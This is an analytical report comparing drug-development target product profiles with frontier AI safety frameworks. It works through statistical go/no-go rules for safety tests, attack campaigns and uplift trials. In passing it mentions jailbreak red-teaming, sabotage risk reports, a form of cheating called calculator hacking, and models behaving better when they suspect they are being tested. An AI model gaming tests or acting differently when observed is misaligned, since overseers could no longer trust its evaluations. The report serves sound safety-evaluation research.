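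| The model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep the current protections or better ones; expects to meet the recommendation | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| The model can replace the scarce experts needed to create novel weapons of this kind | Extend protections of at least the current strength to more uses; advise policymakers on detection and response | A similar argument that holds even for well-resourced teams |
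| People rely heavily on AI systems that could plausibly commit serious sabotage | Report on the systems' abilities, tendencies and monitoring; expects to meet the recommendation | A strong argument that the systems will not carry out sabotage that lastingly raises the odds of a catastrophe |
| The model can automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams | Ambitious security research, full logging of critical AI development, alignment checks, better internal testing of safeguards, externally reviewed reports | A strong argument covering state-backed users, malicious employees and the AI's own goals |

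Anthropic separated its plans from its recommendations because of a collective action problem. Its earlier policy committed it to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low, whatever other developers did. Anthropic now argues that if one careful developer paused while the rest carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the world could end up less safe. So it commits to the measures it expects to achieve regardless of its competitors, and recommends the others without committing to adopt them alone.

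Of everything in these frameworks, the two sets of measures come closest to a minimal and a target level. One is a base that Anthropic expects to deliver anyway, and the other is more ambitious. In places the plan even sets an actual minimum. For known weapons, the filters that screen requests must be at least as robust as the company's first "Constitutional Classifiers". This level is relative, like the one for the blood-pressure drug's side effects, but the comparison is with Anthropic's own earlier product. It rules out filters weaker than that product, though attackers who improve could still get more through a filter of constant strength.

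Some of Anthropic's goals also resemble a target level. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a separate document, sets dated goals for improving its safeguards. One was to develop an internal method for finding jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards, that would match or beat the combined findings of the outsiders it pays to look for them. This goal states a quantity and a comparator, as a drug developer's target would. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives a deadline of 1 January 2027, with "moderate confidence" of success, and reports that the company reached the goal in October 2026.

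The comparison with drug profiles fails on the most important point, what counts as acceptable. A drug at its minimal level is acceptable by definition. Anthropic describes its industry-wide recommendations as what it would take to keep catastrophic risks reliably low. By that description, the recommendations are the minimum, and a developer that delivers only the company plan may fall below it. The difference is small for known weapons and sabotage, because Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendations there. It makes no such prediction for novel weapons, and for automated research it says it cannot guarantee the safety of AI that advanced. The gap between the plan and the recommendations therefore widens as models become more dangerous. Models that fall in this gap may be ones Anthropic itself would consider insufficiently protected, unlike drugs between the minimal and target levels,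 which are decent though not excellent.

A plan is also mostly a list of actions, while a recommendation is a conclusion that the developer should be able to defend. Anthropic could finish every security project on time and still be unable to defend the conclusion, if its models had improved faster than its defences. Both columns of a drug profile list blood pressure, so a developer can see how far a candidate has moved from one level towards the other, but nobody can measure how far a completed logging system has moved a company towards a strong argument that its AI has no dangerous goals.

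Neither column alone determines whether a model is released. Anthropic calls the Roadmap items public goals rather than hard commitments, and reports openly when it misses one. It promises to delay "highly capable" models, those that cross the automated-research threshold, in two situations. If it has a significant lead, it will wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Otherwise the decision rests on a Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months, with extra analyses for significantly more capable models. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate, and the report must explain whether the benefits justify the risks.

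The reports express residual risk in words. Headings in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) describe the expected harm from known misalignment as "low" and unknown severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour as "very unlikely". These phrases commit the company to a view that critics can dispute, but without a level fixed beforehand, readers cannot tell whether "low" was low enough or what result would have changed the decision. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* adds that the Roadmap and the reports are valuable for transparency but still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

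### Google DeepMind and Amazon

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, also has two kinds of capability threshold. At a "critical capability level", a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. A "tracked capability level", new in version 3.1, is a lower threshold meant for significant but less than severe harm. In *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, Rijo (2026) counted five critical levels and two tracked ones, and found that version 3.1 was still the newest in late September. Google used both kinds of threshold to assess its latest model in October, according to its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

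Google also sets an "alert threshold" below each critical level as a safety margin. Reaching it is meant to signal that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. If a model reaches the alert threshold but experts judge that it is still far from the critical level, Google may move the threshold.

A model below all the levels counts as acceptable. Google may release a model that reaches a level for misuse if safeguards have brought the residual risk to "an acceptable level" and the model's weights are secure enough. For a critical level, the company also needs a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for the proposed use. Reviewers should consider how well the safeguards work, how widely Google will deploy the model, what other public models can do and how often people have attempted such misuse before. These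 factors don't define how much risk is too much, and Google concedes that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis".

Amazon's policy appears to attach fewer consequences to bad results. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared the policies of twelve developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Amazon's policy covers how often to test models and how to draw out their full abilities, but it is not among the eight that contain conditions for halting development. Those eight include the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

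### The EU Code of Practice

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a way to comply with the EU's AI Act. A developer that follows it writes a safety and security framework and publishes a summary. OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May, and the document also serves as its framework under a Californian law. It applies the Code's main concepts for such frameworks: risk tiers, a decision on whether to accept the risk, and safety margins.

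The tiers are again capability thresholds. In cybersecurity, Tier 1 covers models that offer no more than public resources do, or that give material help with known methods of attack. Tier 2 repeats most of the definition of High, and Tier 3 repeats the definition of Critical almost word for word. OpenAI has similar tiers for weapons of mass destruction and for loss of control, though most of the loss-of-control tiers are provisional. It has none for harmful manipulation, which it thinks developers can better address by monitoring models after release. The range of harm is wider than in the *Preparedness Framework*, since it includes a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

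To decide whether a risk is acceptable, OpenAI considers the scale and probability of the harm that remains with safeguards in place. If this residual risk is too high, it does not deploy the model without further protection. If the risk is acceptable after allowing for a safety margin, OpenAI may deploy the model, and it records its justification and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. Recording these conditions is potentially very useful because the company then knows in advance what should make it reconsider. Here too, the acceptable level of risk has no number.

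As an example of a safety margin, OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. Such a model faces stricter requirements until the data rule out the danger. Clinical developers tend to place the burden of proof the other way, and AstraZeneca's rule keeps a drug in development while the data cannot exclude that it reaches the target. OpenAI gives no similar example for safeguards, such as requiring a filter to beat its efficacy threshold by some margin. Numerical margins are hard to justify at present. Anthropic dropped a sixfold buffer from its policy in 2024 because it considered the science of evaluations too immature to determine how large a buffer should be.

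### Capability triggers and safety attainments

High and Critical are triggers, and reaching one is a bad sign for safety, whereas a minimal or target level is something the developer wants the product to reach. The two pairs are similar in that each has a lower and a higher level, both fixed in advance. In medicine, a closer parallel to capability thresholds is the laws on controlled drugs, which tighten the limits on prescribing as a drug's potential for abuse rises but do not determine whether a given painkiller is good enough to sell.

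Safety triggers and commercial targets are easy to confuse because the same ability can be both. For example, a model that is good at finding software flaws can help defenders repair them, so a company might list that skill as a target in its commercial plans while its safety team treats it as a reason for stronger safeguards.

OpenAI's High threshold brings in requirements before release, and its Critical threshold brings them in during development. The safeguards face the same test in both cases, so OpenAI has two triggers but only one level of safety, and the thresholds also do not mark out a middle zone for a single decision. Google's tracked and critical levels similarly differ in how much harm a model could do and how thorough an argument the company needs, but both have the same requirement that the residual risk be acceptable.

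Capability tests also differ statistically from drug trials. Sampling error in a drug trial can go either way, but a capability test tends to underestimate what a model can do, because testers may not find the instructions or tools that draw out its full ability. OpenAI therefore treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on the model's ability. Running the same test ten thousand times would estimate that lower bound precisely, but it would not show what determined users could later get the model to do. A developer that used the clinical formulas unchanged to compare such a score with a capability threshold would underestimate the chance of missing a dangerous ability.

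Developers define capability triggers most precisely. Anthropic considers its automated-research threshold met if models could replace its entire research and engineering staff at no more than five times the cost. A doubling in the rate of AI progress would also meet it, if AI had plausibly caused the doubling. In the policy's example, a normal year multiplies the effective scale of AI systems by 9, so a year at double the rate would multiply it by 81, which is two years' growth. OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement includes a model that cuts the time between generations to a fifth of its 2024 length for several months running. Developers describe the safety they require less precisely, in terms such as "sufficiently minimize", "acceptable" and "strong argument".

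Anthropic gives several reasons for this vagueness. It says that it cannot yet specify which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will be enough. It found detailed lists of future controls too rigid, and in 2024 it replaced prespecified tests because they might miss new risks or be stricter than the danger required. These are good arguments against fixing the tests years in advance, but weaker ones against fixing the levels, which apply to the true value of what is being measured, whatever the test. A drug developer can switch to a better scan or blood test without changing the effect it considers worthwhile. An AI developer could similarly state the largest residual risk it would accept, and how sure it must be that the risk is no larger, and then change its tests as the science improved. The harder problem is that nobody can yet estimate the probability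 of a rare catastrophe well. Developers could instead set levels for safeguard performance, such as the share of expert jailbreak attempts that succeed, which is easier to measure but only a proxy for the risk.

Developers also fix the triggers more firmly than the safety tests. OpenAI judges help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021, Anthropic judges novel weapons against a world with only the best models of 2023, and Google compares misuse with a world without generative AI. These baselines keep the thresholds from rising as everybody's models improve, but the level of protection can still change. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones, provided that it says so publicly, does not meaningfully raise the overall risk and stays more protective than the other company. Google considers whether rivals' public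 models have the same ability and weaker protection. Anthropic allows a similar argument, but its board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must approve any report in which it plays a major role. A minimal safety level built on these clauses would therefore depend partly on what other developers release.

A two-level safety profile could keep the capability thresholds and add a minimal and a target safety level for each. For a model at High in cybersecurity, a developer might state the highest success rate for expert jailbreak attempts at which it would still release the model, and the lower rate it is working towards. Both rates would be lower for a Critical model. The capability threshold would determine which pair of levels applies, much as the intended use did in WHO's COVID-19 vaccine profile. No framework described here contains such a profile. The table below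 lists the parts that exist and the parts a developer would have to add.

| Clinical element | Nearest counterpart in AI frameworks | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Target product profile | Safety framework | Covers mainly severe harms, and describes dangers more than desired properties |
| Minimal level | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" severe harm (OpenAI); "acceptable" residual risk (Google) | No value for the level |
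| Target level | Industry-wide recommendations and Roadmap goals (Anthropic) | Missing them does not by itself change a release decision |
| False-go risk | Safety Advisory Group must be "confident" (OpenAI) | No percentage |
| False-stop risk | None | No stated limit on the chance of withholding a safe model |
| Go, no-go, consider | Safety Advisory Group's options: deploy, evaluate further, or change the safeguards or deployment (OpenAI) | No verdict for a well-measured model between two safety levels |
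| Cut-offs for the estimate | Indicative thresholds (OpenAI) and alert thresholds (Google) for capability; efficacy thresholds for safeguards (OpenAI) | Efficacy thresholds have no values in the framework's main text |
| Operating characteristics | None | No figures for how often the rule would release a model at each true level of risk |
| Plan for a "consider" result | Deeper capability studies and further safeguard tests (OpenAI) | No advance rule for turning the new evidence into a decision |
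| Comparison with existing treatments | Comparison with other developers' models | The standard can fall when a competitor is careless |
| Regulator's approval before sale | Decision by company leadership | No outside approval under the companies' own frameworks |
| None in the two-level profile | Capability thresholds | Show when a model needs more protection, but not how much is enough |

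## Turning evaluation results into a verdict

An AI developer that stated both an acceptable level of risk and a required degree of confidence could use the clinical rule to turn a count of test failures into a verdict.

Take a test in which a developer sends a model unsafe requests, such as requests for working malware, and counts how many the model fulfils. The failure rate is the share it would fulfil over an unlimited number of such requests. Suppose that the minimal level is 2% and the target is 1%. The clinical inequalities, adapted to a rate that is better when lower, are then:

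- **Go** if there is at least a 90% probability that the rate is below 2%, and more than a 10% probability that it is below 1%.
- **No-go** if the probability that the rate is below 1% is 10% or less.
- **Consider** in all other cases.

These numbers are only illustrative. They might suit a harm of modest severity, but a 2% failure rate would be far too high for requests about biological weapons.

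### A test with 500 prompts

Suppose the developer uses 500 independent prompts and a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely before the test. After k failures, the posterior distribution of the rate is a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and 501 − k. Any statistical package can calculate the two probabilities from this distribution.

| Failures in 500 | Measured rate | P(rate < 2%) | P(rate < 1%) | Verdict |
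|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | Over 99.9% | 99.3% | Go |
| 5 | 1.0% | 93.6% | 38.6% | Go |
| 6 | 1.2% | 87.4% | 23.9% | Consider |
| 7 | 1.4% | 78.4% | 13.3% | Consider |
| 8 | 1.6% | 67.2% | 6.8% | No-go |

0 to 5 failures mean "go", 6 or 7 mean "consider", and 8 or more mean "no-go". A model with 8 failures gets a "no-go" because it very probably misses the target level, even though it still has a 67% chance of meeting the minimal level.

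Luck can easily account for the difference between 5 failures and 8. The operating characteristics show how often each verdict occurs at three true rates:

| True failure rate | Go | Consider | No-go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (target level) | 61.6% | 25.2% | 13.2% |
| 1.5% | 23.9% | 28.5% | 47.6% |
| 2% (minimal level) | 6.5% | 15.2% | 78.3% |

The error rates differ slightly from the 10% in the rule. The false-go risk is only 6.5%, because failures come in whole numbers and allowing a sixth would raise it to almost 13%. The false-stop risk is 13.2%, because a uniform prior works like adding one failure and one success to the data, so the developer stops at 8 failures instead of the 9 that the count alone would require. This slight bias towards withholding a model is probably tolerable in a safety test, but the developer should know about it.

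### Two kinds of middle result

Now suppose the developer uses 5,000 prompts and the model fails 75 times, a rate of 1.5%. The probability that the true rate is below 2% is about 99.5%, and the probability that it is below 1% is less than 0.1%. The model almost surely meets the minimum and misses the target, so the rule gives "no-go". AstraZeneca's rule does the same for a drug that falls between its two levels, once the trial is large enough. A drug company may sensibly drop such a candidate to spend its money on a better one, but an AI developer with a finished model still has to decide whether the model is safe enough for some use.

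If the model instead fails 6 times in 500, there is a 23.9% probability that its true failure rate is below the target level, a 63.5% probability that it is between the target and minimal levels, and a 12.6% probability that it is above the minimal level. The developer therefore does not know which range the true rate is in, whereas after 75 failures in 5,000 they know it is between the two levels.

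A developer can separate the two cases by adding a fourth verdict, "intermediate", a term borrowed from Abellan and colleagues. A model is intermediate if its failure rate has at least a 90% probability of being below 2% and at most a 10% probability of being below 1%. With 500 prompts, no number of failures meets both conditions, so the small test can never establish that a model is intermediate. With 5,000 prompts, 0 to 58 failures mean "go", 59 to 86 mean "intermediate" and 87 or more mean "no-go", so "consider" never occurs.

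If the developer does not know whether the model's failure rate is below the limit, it should hold the model back and test further. *CORE-RL* (2026), which certifies the reliability of AI control systems by counting failures, finds that the number of trials needed grows rapidly as the measured rate nears the limit. In this example, to be 90% sure that the rate is below 2%, the developer needs 113 prompts if the model never fails, about 400 if the measured rate is 1%, about 1,500 if it is 1.5%, and about 33,000 if it is 1.9%. *CORE-RL* therefore suggests starting with few trials and adding more only while certification still looks feasible.

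If the developer responds to 6 or 7 failures by running another 500 prompts and applies the rule to all 1,000, a total of 13 or fewer failures means "go" and 14 or more means "no-go". A model at the target then gets a "go" 82% of the time instead of 62%. For a model at the minimal level, the chance of a wrongful "go" rises from 6.5% to 9.0%, still under 10%. Further rounds would keep raising this chance, as repeated looks at the data do in a clinical trial, so the developer has to plan any second round before running the first.

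If the developer knows that the model falls between the minimal and target levels, it can strengthen the safeguards and start again, or decide for which users and uses, if any, a 1.5% failure rate is good enough.

Adding prompts also becomes impractical when the harm is rare. With a minimal level of 1 in 10,000, the developer would need about 23,000 prompts without a single failure. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a model with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 would complete a 520-prompt benchmark without a failure 95% of the time. The same benchmark is adequate for a harm that occurs in 1% of cases, since a model with that rate would be very unlikely to complete it without a failure. Kaur puts the practical limit at about 100,000 prompts and argues that for harms too rare to show up in that many, developers should rely on other kinds of evidence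 instead of asking for bigger benchmarks.

### Whether the measured rate is the rate that matters

The calculations so far account only for sampling error. They assume that the test prompts are independent and resemble those the model will receive after release. Both assumptions are usually wrong to some degree, and a larger test of the same kind does not correct the resulting errors.

Test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that fails on one version tends to fail on the others. The standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so 500 prompts provide about as much information as 263 independent ones. With five failures in 500, the probability that the failure rate is below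 2% would then be about 83% instead of 94%, and the verdict would change from "go" to "consider". Kaur treats this correction as a rough guide, but a more exact model would also lower this probability.

A model can also answer the same prompt differently each time. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, and found that judging each prompt by a single response misclassified about 7.5% of prompts, compared with the majority result from 20 responses. It recommends at least three responses per prompt. Repeated attempts also affect what a failure rate means. If a model fulfils an unsafe request 1% of the time and each attempt is independent, a user who asks ten times has an almost 10% chance of succeeding at least once. A developer therefore has to say whether its 2% failure rate applies to a response, a prompt or a persistent user.

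The choice of prompts probably matters more. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of forecasting how often OpenAI's large language models (LLMs) would misbehave after release. The first used the company's usual set of difficult prompts, which had made earlier models misbehave. The second simulated deployment by taking a representative sample of real conversations with an earlier model, having the new model write the next reply, and counting the bad replies. For types of disallowed content whose real frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts.

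The simulated rates were mostly within a factor of two to five of the real ones. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies of a form of cheating called calculator hacking, and the real figure was 35.2. Most of the largest errors arose because the simulation did not reproduce the model's working environment, including its tools, closely enough. When little had changed between models, assuming the previous model's rate worked about as well as the simulation. The results are still useful for setting a release rule, because they show how far a careful pre-release estimate can be from the truth.

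The simulation describes ordinary users, however, and attackers do not send a representative sample of prompts. They keep trying and learn from each refusal. Kaur argues that a whole attack campaign should count as one trial, even if an expert sends a hundred prompts, each adapted to the last answer. Few companies can run many such trials. If 12 expert teams attack a model and all fail, the uniform prior gives only a 23% probability that fewer than 2% of campaigns would succeed.

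A few attack campaigns can still give a developer strong evidence if they break unsafe models much more often than acceptable ones. Suppose an attack team breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. In Kaur's calculation, a single failed campaign then cuts the odds that the model is unsafe ninefold. With a fixed set of prompts, it would take about 4,400 results without a failure to cut the odds as much for a model whose failure rate is either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000. If the team breaks acceptable and unsafe models equally often, a failed campaign gives no evidence about which kind the model is. A developer can estimate the team's skill by giving it a model already known to be unsafe, though Kaur finds that companies almost never report the result.

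Weak elicitation, when testers fail to draw out a model's full ability, causes a similar problem. In a 2024 review of its own compliance, Anthropic reported that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, but judged it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated its models. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would with real users. Williams and colleagues found that models suspected a test about as often in the simulated conversations as in real use, and much more often in traditional evaluations. If a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, the developer could run 5 million prompts and still learn little about how it behaves with customers.

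Contamination occurs when test questions or their answers get into a model's training data. In September, OpenAI reported that Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The company was concerned about contamination, so it built a replacement from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra still took control of the software far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. The new test therefore supported OpenAI's conclusion that the model was extremely capable.

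Replacing a contaminated test with a fresh one usually increases sampling error. If a model succeeds on 10 of 20 tasks, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 33% to 67%. Contamination is more dangerous in a test of refusals than in a test of hacking skill. A model that has learned to refuse the published prompts looks safer than it is, whereas contamination in a hacking test makes a model look more dangerous than it is, so the developer errs on the side of caution.

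According to the same announcement, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 8.5% failure rate is well above a minimal level of 2%, but that alone doesn't justify a "no-go", because the requests were attempts to defeat the model's training, not ordinary unsafe requests, and OpenAI has further filters behind the model's own refusals. A developer needs to specify which test and which layers of protection a minimal level applies to. The announcement also omits the number of requests, which is needed to calculate a posterior probability. Such omissions are common. Kaur examined nine public safety disclosures from leading developers and found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both failures and trials.

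### The zone of ambiguity

For the most serious dangers, developers often cannot tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. In February, Anthropic (2026) described biology as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models now pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk from a given model is low. Passing those tests does not show that the risk is high either, because a model that answers correctly may not be able to help someone make a weapon. A long laboratory trial that the company supported was also inconclusive.

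The developer cannot resolve this uncertainty with more testing, the way it could with 6 failures in 500. The model's scores on the quick tests may already be very precise, but nobody knows how those scores translate into harm, and another thousand biology questions would not help. If a rule answered every "consider" with a bigger test, the developer would keep testing without getting closer to a decision. Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards when it could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. That is a sensible default for a single company, though Anthropic found that its uncertainty weakened its case for asking the rest of the industry to act.

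On 10 February, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, its policy's threshold at the time for models able to do all the work of a junior AI researcher, but that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". The assessment had also become more subjective than the company would have liked. Anthropic therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. In effect, doubt about whether the model had crossed the threshold led Anthropic to do extra work that crossing it would have required.

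Better access has not removed the doubt. In November, METR (2026) published an evaluation of the more capable Claude Mythos 5.2, which it thought unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development, though it was uncertain. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much more internal information, but much of that evidence still had several plausible interpretations, and both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine it. Anthropic also removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot repeat the reasoning. Later in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure. The zone of ambiguity may therefore widen as models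 improve, even if evaluators work harder.

### Trials of AI uplift

A randomized trial can measure how much a model helps real people do something, which a benchmark does not. Researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without AI, then compare the results. The difference between the groups is called uplift. Because assignment is random, the researchers can attribute a difference to the AI rather than to the kind of person who chooses to use it.

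*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off. The main outcome was completing the three central tasks, which 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group did.

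The trial could not rule out that AI helped. The planners had expected 19% of the internet group to finish, but so few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers later pooled the results for all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

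The two-level rule also applies to this estimate. Suppose a developer had set a maximum uplift of 2 and a target of 1.25, with the same 90% and 10% conditions. If the logarithm of the uplift is normally distributed, the probability that the uplift is below 2 is about 87%, and the probability that it is below 1.25 is about 37%. The verdict would be "consider". With a maximum of 2.5, it would have been "go". Eight weeks of laboratory work by 153 people were therefore not enough to settle the verdict at levels a developer might reasonably choose.

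The laboratory result still differed greatly from results on computer-based tests. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy on biology questions and coding tasks from about 5% to over 17%. A developer that relied on such tests alone would have expected AI to help novices in the laboratory much more than Hong and colleagues found. The best reason to run trials, even slow ones, is to correct such expectations.

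Slowness is still a serious weakness. Participants finished in August 2025, and the paper appeared in February 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had released new models before the trial ended. As Anthropic complained, stronger models are usually available by the time such studies end. This delay is common in AI research. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) examined 40 publications and found that the newest model in each was typically about nine months old at publication.

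The models' age matters because their mistakes may explain part of the result. In November, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans) analyzed the participants' notebooks and conversations. In one task, participants had to join the right pieces of DNA. The original paper had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, but many of them had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of those succeeded. Models from 2026 no longer made several of the mistakes that had misled people in 2025. A developer that cited the trial as evidence for releasing a 2026 model would therefore be relying on errors that the new model does not make.

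It is hard to make trials faster without making them worse. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns of companies updating a model halfway through a study, control groups secretly using AI, and samples too small to detect an effect. It recommends fixing the model version, which makes the result clearer but specific to a model that may soon be out of date. It also sets a stricter standard of statistical significance for new claims, which requires more participants.

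A quicker design compares two models. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants used either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 to speed up the same piece of software. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the performance the others reached in eight. Such a trial needs days of work instead of months, and nobody has to work without AI. It measures how much more a new model helps than an older one, which would suit a developer whose minimal level is relative to models already in use. It cannot show whether the older model was safe, and this pilot covered only one harmless task.

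### Adding a safety margin

The rule needs a safety margin because the real failure rate may be worse than the measured one. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) explains that, under the EU's Code of Practice, the margin should allow for weak elicitation, improvements in the model's abilities after the assessment, and safeguards that people circumvent or switch off. The paper finds that developers often leave the margin out.

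The simplest method is to divide both levels by a factor. If the real rate could be twice the test rate, the developer should require a test rate below 1% to meet a minimal level of 2%, and below 0.5% to meet a target of 1%. The factors of 2, 5 and 21 in the table come from the forecasting errors that Williams and colleagues measured.

| Safety factor | Minimal and target levels in the test | Failures in 500 prompts that give "go" | Fewest prompts for "go" if the model never fails |
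|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% and 1% | 0 to 5 | 113 |
| 2 | 1% and 0.5% | 0 or 1 | 229 |
| 5 | 0.4% and 0.2% | None | 574 |
| 21 | 0.095% and 0.048% | None | 2,416 |

With a factor of 5, a test with the original 500 prompts cannot give a "go", even if the model refuses every request. That may be the right result, but the developer should know this before running the test. The factors are only a starting point, because they describe forecasts from real conversations with ordinary users. A test that relies on invented prompts, or that has to account for skilled attackers, could be less accurate.

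A margin can also lead a developer to reject a model that is safe enough. If the test was accurate, a factor of 2 cuts the chance that a model at the target gets a "go" from 62% to 4%. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) acknowledges a similar problem in its own method for certifying AI systems. The method uses Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a very cautious upper limit on the failure rate, so developers might have to retrain or abandon models that are safe enough. In the present example, the inequality would require about 2,880 prompts without a failure, instead of 113, to establish a rate below 2% with 90% confidence. A developer that combined a cautious formula with a large safety factor would be allowing for some of the same uncertainty twice.

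A more careful method treats the test's error as uncertain, like the failure rate itself. Suppose the developer is 95% sure that the real rate is between a fifth of the test rate and five times the test rate, with errors in either direction equally likely. Then, after 75 failures in 5,000 prompts, there is about a 63% probability that the real rate is below 2%, and about a 31% probability that it is below 1%. The verdict changes from "no-go" to "consider". The developer had seemed to know that the model was between the minimal and target safety levels, but the results established this only for its behaviour in the test.

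Under these assumptions, even an unlimited number of prompts leaves a wide middle zone. The model gets a "go" if the test rate is below about 0.7%, a "no-go" if it is above about 2.9%, and a "consider" anywhere between. Only a better test could narrow that range. The upper limit is above the developer's own maximum of 2%, which brings back the clinical rule's leniency towards uncertain results. With that leniency, a company would gain by testing its models badly. To prevent this, the developer can require that a model with a "consider" of this kind stay unreleased until better evidence satisfies the conditions for a "go".

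## How high to set the levels and the permitted error

The levels of 2% and 1% and the required confidence of 90% in the worked examples were arbitrary. A developer that adopts the rule has to defend its choice of all three. These choices matter more than the formula, because a developer that sets its minimal level at 20% can release almost anything even if its statistics are correct.

### How clinical teams choose their levels

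A clinical team usually starts from the standard of care, the treatment that doctors already give. The minimal level is the smallest improvement over it that would persuade a doctor to switch. AstraZeneca's cancer team set this level at 12 months without progression, compared with 10 on the control treatment. The target level often depends on competitors, because the new drug will have to sell against the rival drugs on the market when it launches. The levels also need to take account of regulators' requirements, since a drug that meets the company's minimum but not the regulators' won't reach patients.

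Both levels depend on historical data about how patients do without the new drug, so an error in the data makes both wrong. If patients on the control treatment actually last 12 months instead of 10, a drug exactly at the minimal level adds nothing.

Teams ask experts when data are lacking. *Target Product Profiles for medical tests* (Cocco, Ayaz-Shah and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 44 profiles, all for tests that detect infections. The groups that wrote the profiles typically surveyed the need, wrote a draft, and sought agreement through a questionnaire or a meeting. They named the sources of their draft for 33 profiles. Experts supplied levels for 22 of these and published literature for 22, with some overlap. Nine drew on mathematical models, and only one used pooled data from a systematic review. Many profiles set a price, but none derived it from cost-effectiveness, which weighs a test's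 overall costs against its benefit to patients.

In 16 cases the group did not explain how it reached its decisions. Cocco and colleagues warn that experts anchor on the first number they hear and are often overconfident. From what was reported, industry representatives joined the consensus stage for 14 profiles and patient advocates for three. If an AI developer consulted only its own staff and other developers, the people most exposed to the risk would likewise have little say in how much of it was acceptable.

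Seven of these profiles stated how long their levels would remain relevant, usually five years. A safety level for AI should also have an expiry date, though five years would be far too long.

Targets tend to be too optimistic. Wiklund (2019), in *A modelling framework for improved design and decision-making in drug development*, reports that drugs usually turn out weaker than expected in their profiles. This claim is based on experience rather than a count, but it fits the fact that most drugs fail in development, most often in Phase 2 and for lack of efficacy. An inflated target is harmful under AstraZeneca's rule because the team stops any drug that will probably miss it. Similarly, a safety target that no model can reach would block every release if the developer followed it, so the developer would probably start ignoring it.

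### Four anchors for a minimal safety level

No frontier model has a safety record as long as an established drug's, so a developer has to base the levels on something else. It could use an absolute tolerance for risk, the risk the model adds beyond that of existing tools, the safety record of its previous model, or the balance of benefit and harm.

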